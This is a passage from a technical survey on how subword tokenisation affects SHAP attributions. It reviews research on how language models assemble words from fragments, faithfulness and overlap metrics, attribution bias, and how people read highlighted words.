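| one-token words, split artificially | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| one-token words with a typing error | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
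| words the tokeniser normally splits | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

The last row matters most for SHAP because it covers the words users see in pieces. The model never correctly repeated 22.6% of these words. Some of those failures may be due to the test, since a model could represent a word in a form this prompt doesn't bring out.

### Token erasure

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found evidence against another way a hidden state could pass the repetition test, which is by storing a list of fragments instead of a single representation of the word. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict nearby tokens from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For example, one probe might predict the token at the current position, and another the token before it.

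On most tokens, the probes stayed accurate through the early layers. On the last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, their accuracy dropped sharply in those layers, for both the current token and the preceding ones. Accuracy also dropped sharply on the last tokens of names, but much less on the first. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer reliably identify either "Star" or "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the fragments with a larger unit.

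They also built a score for finding sequences with this pattern in a text. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But it found only 1.6% of the multi-token words in those articles with Llama-2-7B, and about 0.1% with Llama-3-8B. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model failed to assemble a word.

"Erasure" is also too strong a term. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard GPT-style models, two different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last position. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two states that matched. In principle, then, the state at "Wars" still identifies the exact tokens that came before it. A linear probe can no longer recover that information, but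 later layers could still use it.

### How the fragments come together

Kaplan and colleagues studied 5,571 two-token words and found that attention from the second token to the first was strong in the first two or three layers and later fell by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks then added vectors that matched the whole word, usually a few layers before the hidden state did.

To test whether these additions mattered, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They then removed the additions that matched the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of additions chosen at random had little effect.

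A further test connects this to the model's answers. They split the names of countries in two and asked for the capitals.

| Feed-forward additions removed | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| none | 88% |
| random ones | 74% |
| those matching the country's name | 41% |

This is stronger evidence than the probes because disrupting the assembled word changed the model's answer, while a probe can find information that the model never uses.

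Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely by copying parts of one run of the model into another. In one example, they split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". Llama-2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from its fragments, with a similarity of 0.91 to the one-token version in a late layer, but "error" badly (0.48). Both words end in the same token, so any difference must come from the first.

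They copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying it in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap to a normal run of the copied word. A comparable intervention in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only about 6%.

They also used pairs with the same first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. In longer words, the middle fragments help pass the information along. Even in words with six fragments, the process was mostly complete by layer 6.

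The two teams disagree about what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the strength of its output in layer 1 from zero to normal, and the similarity to the one-token word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that looking up a stored entry would have produced a sudden jump. But Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and describe it as combining several vectors, so a smooth rise doesn't rule out their account.

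Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, though the number of layers varied. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten.

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result for GPT-2 without running the model. They used the first attention layer's weights to calculate which earlier tokens each token tends to attend to most. For "iens", the top-ranked token in two attention heads was "sap", as in "sapiens".

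In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested whether adding the vectors of two separately processed fragments approximates the whole word's vector, after a rotation to align the sums with the whole-word vectors. The approximation worked well throughout Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, worked until the late layers of Falcon and Qwen2.5, and mostly failed in Llama 3 and 3.1 after the embedding layer. When the Llama models processed both fragments together, it also worked in their middle layers.

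None of these experiments covers BERT, the model in many SHAP examples. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of where models represent words and their inflections, uses the last fragment's hidden state for BERT as well, citing the work on Llama as its reason. But information in BERT flows in both directions, so the first fragment's hidden state can also draw on the whole word. BERT may well assemble words, but the Llama results give little reason to expect it to do so at the last fragment.

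### Three readings of a fragment score

SHAP compares only outputs, so two networks that return the same output for every masked text get identical scores, even if one assembles words in layer 2 and the other in layer 20. A high score on a word's last fragment is therefore not a sign that the model stores the word there.

The earlier "charmless" example, in which "less" scored −0.7, shows how much a fragment's score leaves open. Someone who sees only that score could explain it in at least three ways:

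- **"Less" identifies the word.** The model treats "charmless" as criticism and needs "less" to recognise it.
- **Hiding "less" creates a different word.** SHAP compares "charmless" with "charm", and part of the score reflects the praise in "charm".
- **The model responds to "less" itself.** It has learned that the string usually means criticism, whatever comes before it.

The model's outputs for the masked texts already provide some evidence. On its own, "less" changes the output by only −0.1, so the model hardly responds to the isolated string. Adding "less" to "charm" changes the output by −1.3, of which −0.7 is the effect of the whole word and −0.6 cancels the praise that "charm" expresses alone. A substantial part of the score for "less" therefore arises because masking it leaves a different word, "charm".

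Testing other words and other splits can further distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of the score.

| Explanation | Output for "char" + "mless" | Score of "less" in "clueless" | Score of "less" in "flawless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "less" identifies the word | still negative | strongly negative | positive |
| hiding "less" creates a different word | still negative | weak, because "clue" is neutral | strongly positive, because "flaw" is criticism |
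| the model responds to "less" itself | closer to neutral | negative | negative |

These tests require passing token ids to the model instead of text. They also need controls, because an unusual split can change the output by itself. Trying several unusual splits of each word, and of words without "less", would show how large that effect is. More than one of the explanations can be true, in which case the tests measure their relative importance.

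Busigin and Pinter's copying method allows a more direct test for a left-to-right classifier. "Charmless" ("charm" + "less") and "flawless" ("flaw" + "less") end in the same token, so a researcher could copy the early attention output at "less" from the "charmless" run into the "flawless" run. If the rating then moved from praise towards criticism, the model would be responding to the combination of fragments, because "less" is the same in both words. This would be a new experiment, since Busigin and Pinter measured similarity between hidden states, not sentiment.

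### When the split itself affects the model

How well a model assembles a word can depend on how the word is split. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicted nearly the same next tokens, such as "technology", as it did for the one-token version. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matched that for the one-token word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits it reconstructed best, and 24% of the time for the worst fifth.

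Such splits are artificial, but the tokeniser's normal choices also affect what a model learns. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measured how much probability a model gives to the same characters when they form one token instead of two. Comparing words inside the vocabulary with words outside it would be misleading, because tokenisers mainly give frequent strings their own entries. Training a new model for every possible vocabulary would take too much compute.

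They used the vocabulary's cutoff instead. BPE adds entries one at a time, so if a vocabulary stops after 32,000 merges, the last string added and the first one left out are almost equally frequent. A sudden jump in probability at the cutoff is then an effect of tokenisation. This method, regression discontinuity, comes from the social sciences, where researchers use it to compare, for example, students just above and just below a pass mark.

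In a model with 57 million parameters, strings that just made the cutoff for the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 if they had been left out. This difference of 2.88 means a string was more than 17 times as probable when it had its own token. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

Lesci and colleagues prove that the effect would be zero in a perfect model. In practice, it fell early in training and then grew again in the small model, and it didn't shrink during training in the larger ones. These models were small and trained only on English, so we can't assume the factor of 17 applies to current systems. The study also measured how likely a model is to produce a string, whereas SHAP usually measures how a string in the input affects the output. It shows that token boundaries can have a lasting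 effect on a model, but it doesn't show how much they change a SHAP score.

Summing the scores of a word's fragments can hide such an effect. Suppose a classifier sorts office emails, and its tokeniser splits "advanced" into "advance" and "d". For the category "unfinished documents", the model associates "d" with "draft", so that fragment gets a score of +0.4, while "advance" gets −0.3. These sum to +0.1, so "advanced" looks almost irrelevant. Someone who saw the separate scores would at least have reason to ask why a single letter matters.

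They wouldn't prove that the split is responsible, though. The direct test is to keep the characters the same, change the token ids and see whether the output changes.

### Tracing contributions through the network

*DePass* avoids masking altogether and follows each token's contribution through the layers of a single run:

1. At the start, each position's hidden state consists only of the contribution of its own token.
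2. Attention moves contributions between positions, using the attention weights from the model's normal run.
3. Each neuron in a feed-forward network keeps its normal activation, and the method divides its output among the tokens.
4. At the end, the method calculates how much each token's contribution adds to the score of the predicted token, before the model converts scores into probabilities.

For step 3, let $a_m$ be the amount that token $m$ contributes to a neuron's input. The token's share of the neuron's output is

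$$\alpha_m=\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'}e^{a_{m'}}}.$$

The shares add up to 1, so the final token scores add up to the model's output. The method hides no tokens, so it creates no half-words and needs no second tokenisation. But it doesn't show what the model would output without a token, because removing the token would change the attention weights and activations.

The formula for the shares is a heuristic, and the choice of formula affects the results. On factual questions, masking the top-scoring 10% of tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% on average with this formula, and by 64.8% and 59.4% with two alternatives.

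*DePass* gives both token and word scores for two prompts, "Catalonia belongs to the continent of" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". For the word scores, it treats all fragments of a word as one unit from step 1.

| Word | Fragment scores | Sum | Score as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | 6.16, 1.27 | 7.43 | 6.38 |
| Danielle | −0.01, 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Darrieux | 2.00, 2.69, 1.36 | 6.05 | 4.12 |

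The sum and the word's own score differ here too, although nothing was masked. The total for the first prompt is almost the same either way (26.19 and 26.16), so the credit that "Catalonia" loses goes to the other words. "To", for example, rises from 1.16 to 1.37.

The formula for the shares explains at least part of this. If all eight tokens contribute equally little to a neuron, each gets about 1/8 of its output, so "Catal" and "onia" together get about 1/4. If they are merged, they count as one unit out of seven and get about 1/7. Merging can also increase the combined share when both fragments contribute strongly to a neuron in the same direction, because $e^{2+2}$ is much larger than $e^2+e^2$. This may be why "Danielle" gains.

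"Catal" scores far higher than "onia", even though a Llama model probably assembles the word at "onia". This is consistent because the scores measure the effect of information at the token where it enters the model, not at the position where the model combines it. *DePass* suggests that a high score on one fragment can mean that the fragment triggers the model's memory of the full word. That is plausible for "Catal", since few words begin that way, but the score alone doesn't establish it.

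Unlike SHAP, this method can also examine a position inside the network. One example uses a feature of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states that is active in texts about climate change. At the word "change", the feature had an activation of 15.7. "Climate" contributed 16.5 and "change" itself only 0.6, while the other words together lowered the activation by about 1.4. The same analysis at "onia" would show how much of the hidden state there comes from "Catal".

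### Fragments as inputs, words as working units

The argument for scoring fragments starts from the fact that the model receives them as input. The model can also fail to assemble them into words, and even when it succeeds, it may keep using the individual tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy text in two ways at once. Some attention heads copy the next token, while others attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word.

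To separate the two, the researchers replaced the output of one set of heads with its average over unrelated texts. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without word-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| translation, synonyms, antonyms | mostly unaffected | much worse |
| copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |

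Without 32 of its token-copying heads, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy exactly. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. Fragments are therefore better units for explaining tasks that depend on exact strings, such as copying a serial number, while words are closer to the units the model uses for tasks that depend on meaning. Sentiment classification probably depends on meaning, though Feucht and colleagues didn't test it.

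Kaplan and colleagues provide further support for words as working units. They gave Llama-2-7B a single vector for each of many words it normally receives in pieces, and based each vector on the hidden states from which they had recovered the word. After a short training run that adjusted only the new vectors, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly on Wikipedia text, compared with 52.2% before, so it could evidently use the assembled words in place of the fragments.

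However, this evidence isn't specific to words separated by spaces. Feucht and colleagues found the same erasure in names as in words, and the sequences they recovered from Llama-3-8B included longer expressions such as "gold medalists". If internal processing determined the choice of players, treating "Star Wars" as a single player would be as justified as treating "Catalonia" as one.

The evidence is also weakest for the words that tokenisers split most often. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude words without a one-token version, which ruled out most rare words, technical terms and names. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, more than a fifth of the naturally split words never reappeared. Finding out whether a BERT model trained on Italian joins "ges" and "sato" into "gessato" would require experiments on that model.

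## How the choice of unit affects tests and readers

Researchers usually test explanations without looking inside the model. Some test faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring units from the text and measuring how much the output changes. Others test plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people consider the reasons, by comparing the highest-scoring units with words that people have marked as important. Both results can change when the units are words instead of tokens, even with the same model and attribution method.

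### Removing the top-scoring units

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with human-marked evidence and proposed a set of metrics for them. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicts, and let $r$ be the units that the explanation selects. The two faithfulness metrics are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r),$$

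where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the selected units and $f(r)$ is the output for those units alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing important units should lower the probability. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the selected units alone should nearly reproduce the original output.

*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) applies both formulas to tokens. It discards tokens with negative scores, selects the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and averages the ten results.

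In an invented example, a model rates the review "good plot and unbelievable cast but the cinematography looks amateurish" 80% positive. The tokeniser splits its ten words into 15 tokens, which SHAP scores in log-odds. "Unbelievable" becomes "un" (−0.10), "believ" (0.50) and "able" (0.20). "Good" scores 0.40, "plot" 0.30, "cast" 0.28 and "amateurish" −0.50 in total, while the other words score zero.

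| Units | Top 20% | Text after removal | Output | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | "believ", "good", "plot" | and unable cast but the cinematography looks amateurish | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 words | "unbelievable", "good" | plot and cast but the cinematography looks amateurish | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The token explanation appears twice as faithful, but part of the drop occurs because deleting "believ" leaves "unable", a criticism the review never contained. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many implementations replace tokens instead of deleting them, to keep the text's length or tokenisation stable. A placeholder between "un" and "able" would prevent "unable" from appearing, but the model would still receive partly hidden words.

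Another problem is that the procedure of Attanasio and colleagues discards negative scores, so it never removes "un", which scores −0.10, even at 100%. With words as units, "unbelievable" has a positive total, so the procedure can remove the whole word.

Two studies can also report comprehensiveness but measure different things. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) removes words instead of tokens and ranks them by absolute score. In the example, this method would remove "unbelievable" and "amateurish". Their effects nearly cancel out, so comprehensiveness could be close to zero even though these are the two most influential words.

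Removing the same amount of text for each type of explanation can make the comparison fairer. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) does this for explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. It counts the unique tokens in the top-ranked spans and removes that many for every type. "Unbelievable" and "good" make up four tokens, so the token explanation would lose "believ", "good", "plot" and "cast". The amounts now match, but removing "believ" from "unbelievable" still leaves "unable" in the text.

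Removing any text can change a model's output, so a test score for an explanation needs a baseline. *ICE* keeps the top 20% of tokens and checks how often they preserve the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. When it deleted the remaining tokens, explanations based on attention or gradients did worse than random in 18 of 56 English settings. Results also depended on how *ICE* removed text. For Llama 3.2 on a test of logical inference, the attention-based explanation beat the random sets 86.4% of the time when *ICE* deleted the other tokens, and 42.6% when it replaced them with tokens from other examples.

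The method in *ICE* also applies to SHAP, which the paper did not test. If an explanation selects whole words, the random sets it is compared with should also contain whole words. Otherwise the explanation could outperform them partly because it leaves readable text while they leave word fragments.

Attanasio and colleagues also measure how well an explanation's ranking agrees with leave-one-out scores. This measure can penalise SHAP for handling split words correctly. If a word is split into three fragments and any one is enough to identify it, SHAP gives each fragment a third of the word's effect, but the leave-one-out scores are all zero.

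In one example, "Great movie for a great nap!", a sentiment model misses the sarcasm and rates the sentence 92% positive. SHAP had the best comprehensiveness (0.41) and sufficiency (0.09) of six methods. But the tokens were six whole words and an exclamation mark, so the result doesn't show how SHAP performs on words split into subwords.

### Overlap with human-marked words

The simplest plausibility metric is intersection over union (IOU), which divides the number of units in both selections by the number in either:

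$$\text{IOU}=\frac{|E\cap H|}{|E\cup H|},$$

where $E$ is the explanation's selection and $H$ is the human one. F1 instead combines precision, the share of selected units that people marked, with recall, the share of marked units that the explanation selected.

Annotators mark words, so a program has to convert their marks to tokens before it can compare them with token scores. If the model splits a marked word, Attanasio and colleagues treat all of its fragments as relevant, so a word of three fragments counts three times. Suppose an annotator marks "good" and "unbelievable", and the model splits only "unbelievable", into three fragments. An explanation that finds all of "unbelievable" but misses "good" then matches three of the four marked tokens, while one that finds only "good" matches one.

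| Explanation selects | Token IOU | Token F1 | Word IOU | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of "unbelievable" | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "good" | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Each explanation found one of two words and made no mistakes, but at token level the first scores three times as high on IOU.

Scoring fragments separately can also lower SHAP's test result for a word it has identified. In the "charmless" example, "less" carried the whole effect and "charm" scored zero. If an annotator marks "charmless" as the reason for a negative rating, only one of its two tokens counts as found. If the token scores are summed, the whole word counts as found.

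DeYoung and colleagues make the metric more forgiving by counting a selected span as a match if its IOU with a human-marked span exceeds 0.5. Whether a span passes this threshold also depends on the tokeniser. Suppose the human-marked span is "unbelievable" and the selected span is "believable". If the tokeniser splits the word into "un", "be" and "lievable", the selection covers two of the three tokens and counts as a match. If it splits the word into "u", "n" and "believable", the same letters cover only one of the three tokens and the selection does not match.

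To turn scores into a selection, Attanasio and colleagues use the same top-$K$ rule as *Learning to Explain*. $K$ is the average length of the human selections, and it has to be counted in tokens. If annotators mark two words on average and a program therefore selects two tokens, it can never cover all of "unbelievable" when that word is split into three or more tokens.

Merging fragments into words may raise the overlap with human marks without making an explanation more faithful. *ICE* compared overlap and faithfulness for three models, with about 400 examples each, and found correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. The samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship, but overlap is a poor substitute for a faithfulness test.

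### What the guardrail's word labels measure

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* applies an overlap test to summed SHAP scores. Its guardrail is a small model that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words responsible. The paper compares it with LIME and SHAP explanations of a classifier trained only on whole-prompt labels, and with a separate word classifier trained only on word labels. The table gives the F1 for unsafe words for the larger version of each model, with training and test data from the same dataset.

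| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP, summed by word | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Word classifier | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Guardrail | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

SHAP beat LIME in 16 of 18 comparisons across all datasets and model sizes. The paper concludes that explaining a model after training is less effective than training it to explain itself. This is true for predicting these labels, but unsurprising, since the guardrail and the word classifier learned from labels of the same kind.

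Those labels came from GPT-4o-mini, not from the classifier that SHAP explains. One human expert labelled 50 prompts from each dataset and agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini's labels, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.44 and 0.55. Many disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as "kill" versus "kill someone". SHAP's low F1 therefore means that its highlights differ from GPT-4o-mini's. If the classifier relied on unexpected words, even a perfectly faithful explanation would score badly.

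The SHAP baseline uses a single tuned threshold, which hides how much the scale of the scores varies between prompts. Suppose the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.05 for the masked prompt to 0.95 for the full one, so the SHAP scores sum to 0.90. If one unsafe word causes the whole rise, it scores 0.90. If the prompt has six unsafe words, any one of which would be enough, each scores 0.15. A threshold of 0.3 catches the single word but misses all six in the other prompt, although SHAP ranks the unsafe words first in both.

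Splitting a word into subword tokens can determine whether its score passes the threshold. If a prompt contains two interchangeable unsafe words, and one is split into two fragments that each identify it, the split word gets two thirds of the credit, as shown earlier. In this example it scores 0.60 and the other word scores 0.30, so a threshold of 0.45 marks only the split word. Tuning the threshold finds the best compromise across such cases, but the final F1 doesn't show how many errors came from the ranking, the threshold or the splits. Reporting F1 separately for split and unsplit words would help, as would a metric based on how words rank within each prompt.

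The paper also tests faithfulness by masking the words its guardrail marks with the most confidence. On AEGIS2.0, the larger guardrail's F1 for classifying prompts fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. The marked words clearly affect the guardrail's classifications. But the test doesn't include masking random words or the words SHAP ranks highest, so it doesn't show that the guardrail's explanations are more faithful than SHAP's.

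### Preferences for certain positions and tokens

An attribution method can also favour some tokens regardless of what the model learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset used only full stops and commas, another used "table", "the" and full stops, and a third used punctuation marks in random order.

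They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT ten times on each dataset, then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. Without bias, every position and every kind of token should come first equally often. The table shows the distance from that even distribution, averaged over the three datasets, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Kind of token, BERT | Kind of token, ModernBERT |
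|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (PartitionExplainer) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Average of all six | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

ModernBERT usually had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens. SHAP's bias was close to the average for BERT. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were near zero for every method, so neither metric showed even the strong bias of the plain gradient.

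Some of SHAP's position bias may come from early stopping. With two special tokens at the top of the tree, splitting 20 tokens completely takes about 1,000 model runs, twice the default limit in the older source code. If SHAP stops before splitting a group, the tokens in that group get equal scores, and a program that always picks the first of them would favour earlier positions. Rerunning SHAP with a higher limit would test this explanation.

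In the second experiment, Kamp and colleagues combined three real sentences in all six orders and trained the models to detect causal statements, which they did almost perfectly. BERT's top-ranked token was in the last sentence slightly too often, especially in texts without causal statements. Position bias can therefore persist when the units are as large as sentences.

These results apply directly only to single-token words, such as "the", because the artificial texts contained no split words. If a position bias added 0.02 to every token near the end of a text, summing would add 0.08 to the score of a four-fragment word and 0.02 to that of a one-token word. Averaging would remove that difference but, as shown earlier, would understate split words. Repeating the experiment with some split words and random labels would show whether summing gives split words higher scores.

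### How people read highlighted words

Even a correct word score can mislead if readers misjudge the colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with words in different shades of red and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with Wikipedia sentences, including a version with real SHAP scores, in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*.

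| Participants | Texts | Source of the colours | Effect of word length on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | English reviews | random | rises up to about 8 letters, then falls |
| 25 | German sentences | random | rises, then levels off at about 15 letters |
| 60 | English reviews | Integrated Gradients | significant |
| 64 | English Wikipedia | random | significant |
| 36 | English Wikipedia | SHAP | significant |

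Colour had by far the largest effect in the first study, so people mostly read the scores as intended. But word length changed the ratings in all five experiments. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a longer word looks more important because it has a larger coloured area. When they replaced the colours with bars of equal width, the length effect disappeared. Adjusting the shades to compensate only produced a different length bias.

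Participants' own opinions also influenced their ratings. They gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, and one gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. Such readers might also discount a strongly coloured "##ing", even if the model relied on it.

The length effect can add to the errors in SHAP's scores. Longer words tend to have more fragments, so they get more of the equal shares that SHAP assigns when it stops early. Up to a point, readers also overrate longer words. A bar chart of word scores corrects the readers' overrating but not the errors in the scores.

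People's ratings of a word also depended on the colour of its neighbours. In the experiment with random colours, people rated a moderately coloured "York" higher if "New" before it had a stronger colour. Strongly coloured neighbours that were unrelated made a word look less important by contrast. With SHAP scores, the significant effect came from the word to the right within a phrase, so it isn't settled whether the left or right neighbour matters more. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep presenting scores word by word.

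If "New" can change how people see "York", "ges" may well change how they see "sato", since the two fragments belong together even more closely. None of these experiments tested that. Schuff and colleagues left out sentences with words such as "it's", because showing them as two tokens would break the spelling, and *More Than Words* merged all fragments before its survey. These studies therefore don't show whether people add up the colours of a split word, judge it by its brightest part or ignore the fragments they can't interpret.

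### What an explanation should disclose

To check a word score, a reader needs enough information to reproduce it. The table lists the information needed and what Ghosh reports for the SHAP analysis of news bias.

| Item | What it lets a reader check | Reported by Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | where words split | yes, each model's own, with a limit of 256 tokens |
| Masker | what the model received in place of hidden text | partly: SHAP's text masker, but no placeholder |
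| Players | which units SHAP could hide separately | yes, tokens |
| Evaluation limit | whether SHAP may have left equal shares on groups | no |
| Aggregation rule | how fragments became word scores | yes, the sum, with rules for finding word boundaries |
| Raw fragment scores | whether another rule would change the ranking | stored, but the results show word scores |

Ghosh also specifies that the scores explain the probability of the "biased" class. SHAP can produce a different ranking for the same model if it explains log-odds instead.

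Ghosh writes that SHAP used part of the test set as background data to establish a baseline, but the library's text masker uses a placeholder instead. A reader therefore can't tell from the description what a hidden word was compared with.

The missing evaluation limit affects the main results. Ghosh used BABE, a dataset of news sentences, many of which are long enough for SHAP to reach its limit before testing every token. Some of the high scores for rare words could therefore be sums of equal shares assigned to their fragments. The raw token scores would show this as runs of identical values. Readers could also add those scores to the base value to check that the total matches the model's output.

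Ghosh links to the code, which could fill these gaps, but only if it also records which version of the SHAP library produced the scores, because an unstated limit or placeholder depends on that version's defaults.
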